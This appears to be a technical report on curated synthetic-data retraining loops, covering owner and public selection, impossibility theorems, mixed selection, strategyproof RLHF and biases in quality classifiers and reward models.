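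For separate tastes, the meaning of the result depends on which targets were used. With the caption's targets, 4 words is the longest length that the owner fully approves of and the closest to what the public wants, as asymmetric refinement predicts. With the text's targets, 4 words is halfway between the owner's maximum of 3 and the public's minimum of 5, a compromise that would count against the theorem. The discussion of the results describes 3–4 words as the owner's range, so the caption is more likely to be correct.

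When their tastes overlap, the owner and the public share only one preferred length, which is 4 words according to the text and 3 according to the caption. An average of about 3–4 words is close to both. Averages also show little about how much lengths vary, since a model that writes 3 words half the time and 5 words the other half averages 4.

Two choosers who want different lengths can produce this kind of spread. In their study of mixed selection, Falahati and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model over 20 rounds with two target lengths, each equally likely to decide a given selection. They measured the entropy of the lengths, which is higher when the lengths vary more. The further apart the targets were, the higher the entropy remained, so the model did not settle on one length in between. The same measure would show whether the two-stage model had settled on 4 words or was still producing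 a mixture of lengths.

The owner also selected more strictly in this experiment, keeping 10% of the sentences in the opening round while the public kept 50% of the responses. If each response can be selected only once, the public can at most double the share of any length. For example, if 20% of the responses have a length that the public wants, at least 60% of its picks must have some other length. Having to keep half of the responses could therefore explain the public's weak influence.

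In every scenario in both experiments, the owner selects first and also keeps a smaller fraction than the public. Letting the public select first, with each side keeping the same fraction, would show how much of the owner's advantage comes from the order.

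## Whether variety, equal influence and independence from the start can be combined

Two-stage selection can end in a compromise that removes the favourites of both the owner and the public. A better loop might keep both sides' favourites, give the two sides equal influence and reach the same result whatever the first model produced. According to a theorem in *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati and colleagues, no loop can do all three if the two sides have different sets of favourites. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named. They support the theorem for two-stage selection with very large pools, but show that a loop can have all three properties if a lottery decides who picks each training example.

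### The three properties

Let F_O be the set of outputs that the owner likes best, and F_P the set that the public likes best. The theorem applies when F_O and F_P differ, and it rules out having all of these at once:

- **Full coverage.** The outputs that only the owner likes best keep a share above some positive level in the long run, and so do those that only the public likes best. In symbols, lim inf p_t(F_O \ F_P) > 0 and lim inf p_t(F_P \ F_O) > 0.
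- **Symmetric influence.** The final distribution p_∞ stays the same if the owner and the public swap rewards, so p_∞(r_O, r_P, p_0) = p_∞(r_P, r_O, p_0).
- **Independence from the start.** Any two first models that can produce every output lead to the same p_∞.

Full coverage is a weak requirement because it protects only top choices, so an output that everyone ranks second may disappear. It also fails by definition if the owner's favourites are only some of the public's favourites, because the owner then has no favourites to protect that the public doesn't share.

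In their abstract, Falahati and colleagues extend the result to every recursive mechanism that uses Bradley-Terry choices. They conclude that designers must accept uniform outputs, unequal influence or a lasting dependence on the first model.

### What two-stage selection can keep

Suppose output A is worth g to the owner and nothing to users, while B is worth g to users and nothing to the owner. If pools are very large and the users' picks supply the next round, the two selections cancel out, and each full round leaves the shares of A and B unchanged. Both outputs survive and neither side gains an advantage, but the first model permanently determines the shares.

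The equal influence is visible only in the users' picks. If g is 1 and the two outputs start at 50% each, the released model produces 73% A in every generation, because only the owner has selected at that point. If the two sides swapped rewards, it would produce 27% A. Users therefore see an uneven mixture, although the dataset stays balanced.

The balance also requires the two values to be exactly equal. If A is worth 1.01 to the owner and B is still worth 1 to the public, the odds of A grow by 1% a round, and A slowly replaces B.

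In general, two-stage selection with very large pools leaves only the outputs with the highest sum of rewards, in their original proportions. The favourites of both sides can survive only if they tie for the highest sum, and then their shares depend on the first model. Full coverage and independence from the start are therefore incompatible here, even if influence is unequal. Giving the owner more power would not add variety, so designers have fewer options than Falahati and colleagues suggest.

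### Letting a lottery pick the chooser

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati and colleagues study mixed selection, in which such a lottery gives each choice to the owner with probability q and to the public with probability 1 − q. With perfect learning, the next model is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · (q · H_O(x) + (1 − q) · H_P(x)).

Two-stage selection multiplies the two selection weights, so a weight near zero from either side is enough to eliminate an output. Mixed selection adds the weights, each multiplied by its probability, so strong support from one side can make up for a weight near zero from the other.

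Take the same A and B again. While A is rare and pools are very large, its weight is e^g when the owner picks and e^−g when the public picks. With even odds, the average is

(e^g + e^−g) / 2 = cosh g,

which is greater than 1 for any g above zero. It is 1.54 for g = 1 and 3.76 for g = 2. B grows in the same way when it is rare, and the mixture moves steadily towards 50% each from any start that contains both outputs. The table shows the share of A for g = 1:

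| Share of A at the start | Two-stage, after any full round | Mixed, after 10 rounds | Mixed, after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 27% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 56% | 51% |

All three properties hold in this loop. Both favourites keep half of the outputs, swapping the rewards changes nothing, and the starting shares have no lasting effect. Small differences in strength also have only small effects under mixed selection. If A is worth 1.01 to the owner instead of 1, its final share is 50.5%, not 100%. The impossibility theorem therefore covers two-stage selection but not every loop that uses Bradley-Terry choices. Falahati's view in the thesis that brings the two loops together fits this result better. He argues that the way a loop combines preferences determines whether models collapse, compromise or remain pluralistic.

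Independence from the start has one exception, which applies to every closed loop in which choosers respond only to rewards. If the owner and the public are each indifferent between two outputs, nothing changes the relative proportions of those outputs. The first model therefore still determines how the owner's half is divided between them, but not the size of that half.

### Pool size and uneven odds

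Mixed selection needs pools of at least three outputs to have this effect. In a pair of one A and one B, the owner picks A as often as the public picks B, so if each side is equally likely to do the picking, A wins half the time. Both outputs then have an average weight of 1, and their shares don't change. A larger pool helps the rare output because whichever side picks is more likely to find its favourite there. For g = 1, a rare output's share grows by 10% a round with pools of three, 17% with pools of four, 36% with pools of ten and 54% with very large pools.

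If the odds are uneven and pools are very large, the final share of A is

(q · e^g − (1 − q)) / (e^g − 1),

or zero if this is negative. An owner who picks 30% of the time might expect 30% of the outputs to be A. With g = 5 the final share is indeed 29.7%, but with g = 2 it is 24% and with g = 1 only 7%. A side with mild preferences often picks the other side's favourite, and this hurts the smaller side more. At g = 1, a side loses its favourite altogether if it picks less than 27% of the time.

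Falahati and colleagues note that q can stand for the relative size of two user groups or for a decision about how much influence each preference should have. The loop therefore gives the preferences equal influence only if someone sets q to one half. To run such a loop, an owner would also have to show users outputs it hadn't filtered, then fill a fixed share of the training set with the users' picks. Owners today usually filter before release, which is closer to two-stage selection.

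### When both favourites survive

The general proof by Falahati and colleagues concerns near-favourites, outputs whose reward is within a small margin ε of a side's maximum. For very large pools, it needs two conditions. The first is that the average weight of all other outputs is below a fixed number less than 1 in every round. Their combined share then shrinks by at least that factor each round, and in the long run only near-favourites remain.

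The other condition limits leakage, which is the boost that one side's selection gives to the other side's favourites. Suppose the owner's reward for every near-favourite of the public is at least Δ − ε below the owner's maximum. The leakage is then κ_O = e^−(Δ − 2ε), and κ_P is the same quantity for the public. If the share of the owner's near-favourites settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value lies between

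(q − κ_O) / (1 − κ_O) and q / (1 − κ_P).

For A and B at even odds with ε = 0, this range is 21% to 79% at g = 1, and 49.7% to 50.3% at g = 5. Falahati and colleagues guarantee that both groups survive if q is greater than κ_O and 1 − q is greater than κ_P. With even odds, this requires g above 0.69. But in this simple case both outputs survive for any g above zero, according to the formula with cosh g, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

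A strong compromise violates the condition on other outputs. Suppose g is 1 and the model can also produce C, worth 0.8 to each side. When A and B make up half of the outputs each and C is rare, C has a weight of

e^0.8 / ((e + 1) / 2) = 1.20,

so it grows by 20% a round. Once C dominates, A and B each have a weight of 0.84 and die out. Mixed selection then ends with a single output, as two-stage selection does.

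Multiplying all rewards by five reverses the outcome. A and B are now worth 5 to one side and nothing to the other, and C is worth 4 to both. A rare C has a weight of 0.73 and disappears. Even if C starts out dominant, A and B have a weight of 1.37 and replace it. Neither side has changed its ranking of the outputs, and C is still worth 80% as much as a favourite, but both sides now choose more decisively, so each nearly always takes its favourite when the pool contains it. To survive, a compromise must be worth more than 62% of a favourite when a favourite is worth 1, more than 86% when it is worth 5, and more than 93% when it is worth 10. Under two-stage selection with very large pools, C wins at every scale because it always has the highest sum of rewards.

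### Nash bargaining

Falahati and colleagues also describe the result of mixed selection as a fair compromise in the mathematician John Nash's sense. In Nash's bargaining theory, two parties agree on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. A weighted version raises each gain to a power that reflects that party's bargaining strength.

The theorem considers mixtures with a share α of the owner's favourites and 1 − α of the public's. Each side's fallback is the average reward it would get if the model produced only the other side's favourites. If Δ_O and Δ_P are what each side would gain by getting only its own favourites instead, a mixture gives the owner a gain of αΔ_O and the public a gain of (1 − α)Δ_P. The weighted product is

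(αΔ_O)^q · ((1 − α)Δ_P)^(1 − q),

which is greatest at α = q. As leakage disappears, the loop also approaches a share of q, so the two results agree.

This fairness is weaker than it may seem. Δ_O and Δ_P don't affect the best α, so a side that cares a lot gets no more than one that cares a little. The bargaining strengths are the lottery odds that somebody chose beforehand. The theorem also compares only mixtures of the two sides' favourites. In the example with fivefold rewards, the loop ends with half A and half B, which gives each side an average reward of 2.5. A Nash bargain over all three outputs would result in C, which gives each side 4.

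With very large pools, the loop in fact maximises a different product:

E[e^r_O]^q · E[e^r_P]^(1 − q).

This replaces average rewards with the average number of raffle tickets that each side gives an output. An output's average weight equals the rate at which the logarithm of the product rises as the model produces more of that output. Because this logarithm is concave, each round raises it by at least the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one, so the product never falls. If the number of possible outputs is finite and the first model can produce all of them, the loop approaches the highest possible product, so the start has no lasting effect except on ties.

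The loop therefore reaches a Nash bargain over tickets rather than rewards, with zero tickets as the fallback. Because tickets grow exponentially with reward, a gamble can earn more tickets on average than a certain reward, even when the gamble's average reward is lower. At the fivefold scale, a certain reward of 4 earns 55 tickets, while an even chance of 5 or nothing earns 75 on average. The mixture of A and B wins by this measure, even though C would give both sides a higher average reward.

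### Experiments on mixed selection

The simplest experiment used points in a plane. Falahati and colleagues began with a single broad cluster centred halfway between two target points, and each side's reward fell with the squared distance from its own target. They ran 50 rounds, with 100 candidates and 500 picks in each. The final shares of the two clusters closely tracked q as it ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. But the team had built the right number of clusters into the model, which fitted one in the early rounds and exactly two after that.

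The theory also roughly predicts the distance at which the two clusters merged, which was about 2. If all outputs are at the midpoint between two targets a distance d apart, an output a distance x from the midpoint towards one of the targets has a weight of e^(−x²) · cosh(dx) at a temperature of 1. For small x, this exceeds the midpoint's weight of 1 only if d is greater than √2, or about 1.4. Below that distance, the midpoint is a strong compromise and has the highest weight.

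The most detailed results come from the CIFAR-10 photographs. The set-up followed the airplane experiment by Ferbach and colleagues but ran for 25 rounds, and each preference rewarded one class of picture. The next table compares the measured entropy of the classes with the entropy of a mixture that exactly matches the lottery odds:

| Preferences and odds | Measured entropy | Entropy of a matching mixture |
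|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032 | 0 |
| Two, 10/90 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| Two, 20/80 | 0.113 | 0.50 |
| Two, 30/70 | 0.036 | 0.61 |
| Two, 40/60 | 0.791 | 0.67 |
| Two, 50/50 | 1.098 | 0.69 |
| Three, equal | 1.357 | 1.10 |
| Four, equal | 1.670 | 1.39 |
| Five, equal | 1.687 | 1.61 |

The lower half of the table supports the main claim that mixed selection preserves variety. Entropy rises with the number of equally likely preferences, and the Fréchet inception distance falls from 100 with one preference to 78 with two and 36 with five. Some of that fall is expected, because a model that still produces five classes is closer to a ten-class dataset than a model that produces only one.

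The result at odds of 30/70 is a problem for the theory. The theorem from Falahati and colleagues predicts that the minority's preferred class will keep a share close to 30% when leakage is low. But the entropy was 0.036, which means that all classes except the most common one together made up at most about 0.6% of the images, even though the minority preference was used to pick nearly a third of the training examples in every round. Falahati and colleagues describe this as a partial collapse towards the dominant preference when the odds are uneven.

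Small pools could explain this row. With firm preferences, the theory predicts that the minority's class falls to about 0.7% after 25 rounds if pools contain three images, but stays near 30% if they contain 20. Weak rewards would have a similar effect, since a side that picks 30% of the time loses its favourite in very large pools if g is below 0.85. The paper gives neither the pool size nor the strength of the rewards for these runs. The team kept 2,500 of 50,000 images in each round, which suggests pools of 20. If so, the theory's prediction is wrong for this row.

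Small pools would not explain the rest of the table. The entropy of two classes can't exceed 0.69, so the measured 1.098 means images of other classes were still present after 25 rounds. Under the theory, they should have disappeared, as they nearly did with a single preference. Real networks evidently depart from perfect learning in ways that sometimes preserve variety and sometimes destroy it.

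The GPT-2 experiment with two target lengths leaves a similar gap between theory and measurement. Each reward had its own target length and fell by 1 for every word the output was above or below it. In the theory, any length between the two targets has a weight below 1 when it is rare, so only the two target lengths survive, and the entropy is 0.69 whatever the distance between them. But the measured entropy rose with that distance, so the model must have been producing a spread of lengths, not just two.

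Falahati and colleagues also replaced the classifier with three programs that predict how people would rate a picture: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. The Fréchet inception distance rose to between 60 and 72 with one predictor as the only chooser, settled at 52 to 58 with two, and stayed near 44 with all three. A predictor's scores mostly kept their variance only if that predictor took part in the selection. For example, a mixture of PickScore and ImageReward lost about as much variety in aesthetic scores as a single chooser did. A lottery therefore protects the differences its participants care about but does little to protect those that matter only to people left out.

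In a final test, closer to commercial practice, the team retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 30 rounds on selected answers that the model generated, 500 in each round. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. Selecting for only one of these qualities made the answers worse on the other, while an even lottery kept both scores competitive. About 60% of the word pairs in the answers were distinct with the lottery, compared with 47% to 49% with a single reward.

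This test provides little evidence about opposed tastes, because an answer can be both helpful and safe. Such answers are strong compromises, and under the theory they can take over. A loop would be expected to score high on both measures whether it converges on compromises or keeps two separate groups of answers, and the count of distinct word pairs doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Who goes first

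In a second impossibility theorem in *The Alignment Game*, Falahati and colleagues state that no asymmetric sequential mechanism can combine order parity, Pareto optimality and uniqueness. Order parity means that the final distribution is the same whichever side selects first. Pareto optimality means that no other distribution would raise one side's average reward without lowering the other's. Uniqueness means that each pair of rewards leads to one outcome, regardless of the starting point or how the mechanism breaks ties.

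Two-stage selection with very large pools has all three properties in the example with A, B and C at the original scale. C wins with the stages in either order and from any start that includes it. C is also Pareto optimal, as any output with the highest sum of rewards must be. Uniqueness fails only when several outputs tie for the highest sum, as A and B do when C is absent. The theorem requires uniqueness for every pair of rewards, so ties alone make it true, but a tiny change in one reward removes the tie and therefore the conflict.

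Falahati and colleagues might reply that such a loop is not asymmetric, since the order does not affect its result. But if "asymmetric" means that the order matters, order parity fails by definition, regardless of the other two properties. The conflict is more serious with small pools. When both sides choose from pairs and there are only two outputs, the order and the starting shares can both determine which output survives.

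Mixed selection has no order, so it satisfies order parity, but it can fail Pareto optimality. With fivefold rewards, it ends with half A and half B, although both sides would prefer C.

### Whether honesty pays

Falahati and colleagues also prove that reporting preferences honestly is weakly dominant for each side, meaning it does at least as well as any other report, whatever the other side does. In their theorem, each side's payoff is the average of its true reward over the final distribution.

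The example with A, B and C contradicts this if pools are very large and the users' picks supply the next round. With honest choices, C has the highest sum, and each side gets 0.8. Now suppose the public chooses as if all its rewards were ten times as large. The sums become 1 for A, 10 for B and 8.8 for C, so B wins and the public gets 1. Any exaggeration by a factor of more than four is enough. The owner can do the same:

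| | Owner honest | Owner exaggerates tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| **Public honest** | C wins; each side gets 0.8 | A wins; owner gets 1, public gets 0 |
| **Public exaggerates tenfold** | B wins; owner gets 0, public gets 1 | C wins; each side gets 0.8 |

If these are the only two options, each side does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, they reach C again, but sooner.

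Users need no special skill to exaggerate. An honest Bradley-Terry chooser in this example picks B over C only 55% of the time, because the difference in reward is small. With tenfold exaggeration, that rises to 88%. A user who clicks on the better output every time exaggerates even more. To be honest in this model, a user has to pick the worse output at exactly the right rate, here 45% of the time, and few people would do that deliberately.

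The theorem does follow from asymmetric refinement, the outcome that Falahati and colleagues derive for opposed tastes. If only the owner's favourites can survive, the owner is in effect a dictator, so honesty is safe for both sides. The owner gets its maximum by naming its favourites truthfully. The public can't save anything else, so it does best by picking out what it likes most among them. Exaggeration achieves nothing because only the ranking counts.

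This fits a classic result about voting, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to RLHF with several raters who may misreport their preferences. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. By the theorem, such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options, so with k raters it can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. With two raters, an owner and a public, it can guarantee at most half. In the example, an owner who always decides would choose A, which gives the two sides an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for C.

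Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that existing RLHF methods for raters with different preferences are not strategyproof. For one such method, they construct a case in which a single rater ruins the result for everyone else by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

A side can gain by exaggerating under mixed selection too, but it cannot eliminate the other side's influence. Suppose the options are again A, B and C at the original scale, with even odds and very large pools. If both sides are honest, C takes over and each side gets 0.8. If the public exaggerates sixfold, the loop ends with 69% B and 31% C, and the public gets 0.94. If it exaggerates tenfold, C disappears and the owner's favourite, A, returns. The loop then ends with 79% B and 21% A, and the public gets 0.79, slightly less than it would if both sides were honest. With only A and B,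 the public can never raise B's share above 79% if the owner's preference has a strength of 1, or above 50.3% if it has a strength of 5.

For larger groups, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates a separate reward for each rater, then takes the median across raters of each feature's weight. It uses cautious estimates where data are scarce. A rater who exaggerates tenfold can shift an average a long way but barely moves a median. Under further assumptions about the data and the available policies, the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best average reward as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The method would not help with only an owner and a public, because the median of two numbers is usually defined as their average.

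## What owners' filters favour

The theory takes the owner's reward r_O as given, but in practice a program computes it, because nobody can read millions of answers or billions of web pages. Developers use such programs to pick the best of many answers from a model and to decide which web pages enter the training data. These programs also respond to features that their makers never meant to reward, and repeated selection can turn a slight unintended preference into a strong bias.

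### Keeping the best of many answers

In best-of-many sampling, a developer has the model write N answers to one prompt, scores them and trains the next model on the highest-scoring one. The score can come from a reward model or from a checker that accepts or rejects each answer, for instance by running code against tests. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the version with a checker "generate-verify-retrain" and names DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, as an example of its use.

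Picking the top score is stricter than a Bradley-Terry choice, because the best answer always wins, however small its lead. An answer that outscores a share F of the model's answers beats all N − 1 rivals with probability F^(N−1), so its selection weight is

H = N · F^(N−1).

With four answers per prompt, an average answer (F = 0.5) has a weight of 0.5, and the best answers have a weight close to 4. Only the top 37% of answers gain share. This falls to the top 17% with 16 answers per prompt and the top 6% with 64.

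Since only the order of the scores counts, a feature that hardly affects the score can still decide the winner. Suppose all four answers in a pool are correct and equally clear, but the reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers with bulleted lists. An answer with a list then wins whenever the pool contains one, so if half of the model's answers use lists, about 94% of the winners will.

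The reward model is itself a product of filtering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI built eight Bradley-Terry reward models. The company gathered 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them. In the first stage, which covered about one million pairs, people labelled some pairs and language models labelled more, using the human labels as examples. In the second stage, which involved no people, a pair went straight into the dataset if the reward model from the first stage already agreed confidently with its label. The final models therefore learned partly from pairs that an earlier model had selected.

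A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still predict human preferences only roughly. One of Skywork's models with 8 billion parameters scores 93.7 on RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, but 70.6 on a benchmark of real human preferences. Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench derive from the same base model or learned from very similar data. Owners who choose different reward models may therefore still favour much the same outputs.

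### Scoring web pages

Developers filter web text with quality classifiers, small models that give each page a score. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. A developer collects a set of good documents, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keeps the fraction of pages that most resemble the good ones.

In another version, a large language model grades a sample of pages and a small classifier is trained to predict the grades. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The resulting classifier then cut the whole collection to 1.3 trillion tokens. Later projects copied the method for other languages. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, used a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-32B, to grade 320,000 documents for usefulness and toxicity.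 For the Arabic system *Fanar* (2025), the sample was one million documents and the classifier was about 70% accurate, roughly as good as the English original.

These filters discard most of the pages they process. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,904 unfiltered pages from the public web archive Common Crawl through reconstructions of three well-known pipelines. C4 kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb 8.7% and DCLM 0.2%. Much of the loss is due to language rather than quality, since only 28% of the pages were in English. DCLM's classifier on its own passed 11.2% of the real English pages.

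Strict filtering has clear benefits. A model trained on FineWeb's educational subset scored the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, as one trained on almost ten times as much text from a rival dataset. But MMLU resembles the text that the classifiers used for filtering rank highly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* compared classifiers built on different sets of good examples and found that the pages they rank highly tend to resemble benchmark datasets.

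Training on benchmark material can improve test scores while making a model's writing worse. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French-English models that were deliberately trained on benchmark questions in the last stage of training. Scores rose by up to 17 points even on a benchmark left out of the training data. But when a language model rated story continuations, coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point as the share of benchmark data rose from zero to 50%. Filtering with a quality classifier increases the share of such material far less, so this experiment shows only the direction of the risk, not its size.

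### How a side effect becomes a bias

A filter spreads any trait that it happens to reward, even slightly. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and half use lists, with no connection between the two. The owner's filter gives 1 point for a correct answer and, by accident, 0.3 points for a list. With very large pools and Bradley-Terry choices, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.72 and the odds of a list by 1.35:

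| Round | Correct answers | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 71.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.3% |

The first five rounds mostly do what the owner wants. The next five raise the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point and the share of answers with lists by more than 13 points. An owner who measures only correctness would see it improve and then level off, but would miss that the style of the answers keeps changing.

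Ferbach and colleagues produced this effect with real networks, in the CIFAR-10 experiment that rewarded pictures for being easy to recognise. The classifier that scored the pictures, a standard network called VGG11, labels 92.39% of test images correctly. For each picture x it outputs ten probabilities q_i(x), one for each class, and the reward was

r(x) = 15 · max q_i(x).

The formula treats all ten classes, such as ships and cats, alike. A picture that the classifier recognises with 99% confidence is about 4.5 times as likely to be selected in each draw as one recognised with 89% confidence.

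When the generator trained only on the winning outputs, the average reward rose steadily, but the class shares diverged over 20 rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Even a 10% advantage in selection weight in every round turns a 50–50 split between two classes into 87–13 after 20 rounds.

Three independent runs gave almost the same curves, so chance does not explain the result. The pictures seemed to improve, with precision rising more than in the airplane experiment.

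A developer can prevent this bias by selecting within each class. When Yi and colleagues filtered generated pictures of handwritten digits, they kept the best 10% of the pictures of each digit, since digits that are easy to draw would otherwise have dominated the training data. Selecting by class protects only labelled differences, however, and their checker still tended to reject unusual ways of writing the same digit.

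### A preference for machine-written text

Some quality classifiers are trained with model-written text as examples of good text. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that DCLM's classifier treats model-written answers to instructions as good text and ordinary web pages as bad text. *GneissWeb* (2025), which reuses that classifier, reports that the good examples also include popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GneissWeb adds a second classifier, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had graded as educational. A classifier trained this way could easily give text a high score just because it reads like a language model's writing.

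Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style matters. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), they took 100,000 web pages from FineWeb and had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three widely used classifiers:

| Average score | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
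|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Rewritten pages | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| Increase | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

At the usual threshold of 3, the classifiers let through between 5% and just over 7% of rewritten pages whose originals had scored 2 or lower. With FineWeb-Edu, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Every rewritten page was both machine-written and encyclopedic in style, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two traits on the scores. The rewriting may also have changed some of the content.

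The scores are too high partly because of the language models that supplied the grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people grade each of 100 pages using the same written criteria as Llama 3.1 70B, and the people's grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most when rewritten, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

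Zhang and colleagues compared machine-written and human text directly. The machine-written text came from an online service that generates deliberately faulty material, and they found errors in 70% of the documents they checked by hand. DCLM's classifier still passed 42.6% of the generated text, nearly four times the rate for real English pages. Most of the generated text imitates technical documentation, so here too the format may matter more than who wrote it. DCLM's full pipeline, which also applies simpler rules, rejected nearly all of the generated text.

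If a classifier favoured all machine-written text this strongly, an owner who used it to improve quality would raise the share of machine-written pages in a web collection from 20% to 49%. The share of fresh human data would fall from 80% to 51%.

Experiments on search models suggest that such preferences come from training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) trained models that rank passages by how well they answer a question. One of them, Contriever, strongly favoured human passages after training on a human-written collection, scoring +96.4, where positive numbers favour human text. After training on a machine-written version of the same collection, it scored −49.7. Search models do not choose training data, but a quality classifier trained on machine-written examples of good text could acquire the same bias.

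Owners also use language models as judges, which compare or grade answers directly. A judge might favour answers from its own model family, which would be especially harmful in a loop where one model both writes and judges. None of the comparisons above tests this, because they compare machine text with human text, not with another model's text. As a precaution, Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of several language models to limit the bias of any single one, and randomised the order of each pair of answers.

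Quality standards can pass from one model to later ones through data selection. Llama 2's quality scores helped select Llama 3's training data, and Llama 3 then graded pages for FineWeb. Any quirk in how Llama 2 scored pages could therefore have influenced what later models learned, including models from other companies.

### Whose taste the filter contains

LAION-Aesthetics shows how far the taste of a small group can spread. A program selected its images from across the web for their looks. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the program learned from ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a 2022 dataset of generated images. That dataset's documentation warns that the raters were not a diverse group. Most were Western, educated and from rich, industrialised democracies.

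Text filters have a similar slant. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on web pages popular with Reddit users favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) compared online comments by people and by language models, and found that standard filters favour structured, factual text over the style people use on social media, whether a person or a model wrote it. A filter can therefore disadvantage ordinary human conversation without favouring text because a machine wrote it.

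An owner may not notice such a bias if the tool that filters the training data also grades the finished model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes this problem with Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity. Google and DeepMind have reported removing pages it flags from their training data, and researchers have also used it to test models for toxic output. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text in some dialect, the filter removes that text from the training data, the model rarely writes in the dialect, and the model then scores as less toxic.

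### What happens when the checker is slightly wrong

Yi and colleagues analyse filtering in linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients θ that link inputs x to a result y. The true coefficients are θ*, and the model starts with an estimate from a limited set of real data. It then generates examples, a checker accepts some of them, and the model re-estimates θ from those alone. The checker has its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts an example if

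|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where a smaller r makes the checker stricter and σ_c allows for noise. The checker's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

A single round of filtering reduces the random error left over from the small real dataset by removing examples far from the checker's predictions. It also pulls the model's estimate towards θ_c, which adds error if the checker is biased. Filtering therefore helps when the model's random error is large, the checker's bias is small, and enough examples survive to keep new sampling error low.

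Over many rounds, only the pull towards the checker remains. Yi and colleagues prove that there is a number ρ below 1 for which

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + a term for sampling noise,

where θ_k is the estimate after k rounds. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore ends at θ_c, whatever the truth is. Strictness affects how fast it gets there but not where it ends.

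For example, suppose the right answer is 10, the model's outputs scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 1, and the checker believes the answer is 11 and accepts anything between 9 and 13. It rejects many more outputs above 13 than below 9, so the accepted outputs average 11.7. When a new model is centred on 11.7, the checker again rejects more high outputs than low ones, so the next model's centre is lower still. The centre reaches 11.2 after five rounds and about 11.1 after ten. It stops moving at 11, where the checker rejects high and low outputs equally.

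The filter has reduced the model's error from 2 to 1. But it would also move a model that started at 10.2 to 11, increasing that model's error from 0.2 to 1. If the checker accepted only outputs between 9.5 and 12.5, both models would reach 11 sooner.

The outcome depends on a limit in what the model can learn. A model that copied the accepted outputs exactly would never again produce anything outside the accepted range, so the loop would stop after one round with its average at 11.7. The model in the example can only shift a bell curve of fixed width, so some outputs in each generation fall outside the range and the checker removes them again. Yi and colleagues' regression model has the same limit, because it re-estimates only its coefficients. Real networks lie somewhere between these cases, since they copy their data imperfectly but are less rigid than these two models.

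In the experiment with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own pictures after a checker had filtered them. The best version reached a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality collapsed. The improvement came from the checker, which was trained on 60,000 real images and passed some of that information to the generator through its choices. Checkers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and with the weakest ones the generator levelled off early or got worse.

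The team also retrained a small language model for 15 rounds on its own news summaries, keeping only the 12.5% that shared the most words with summaries written by people. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain. This filter relied on human summaries for comparison, which owners rarely have for new text.

### Whether to keep the easy or the hard examples

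A filter can be accurate and still select the wrong kind of example. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) study a classifier that learns from examples labelled by an imperfect generator. A filter selects examples by difficulty, with those closer to the boundary between two classes counted as harder. They prove that when data is abundant and the filter is excellent, keeping the hard examples works best if the generator is also excellent, and keeping the easy ones works best if the generator is poor.

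In simulations that compared keeping hard examples with random selection, a small selection beat the full dataset only when data were plentiful and the generator was strong. In the other three combinations of data quantity and generator strength, using the full dataset was best.

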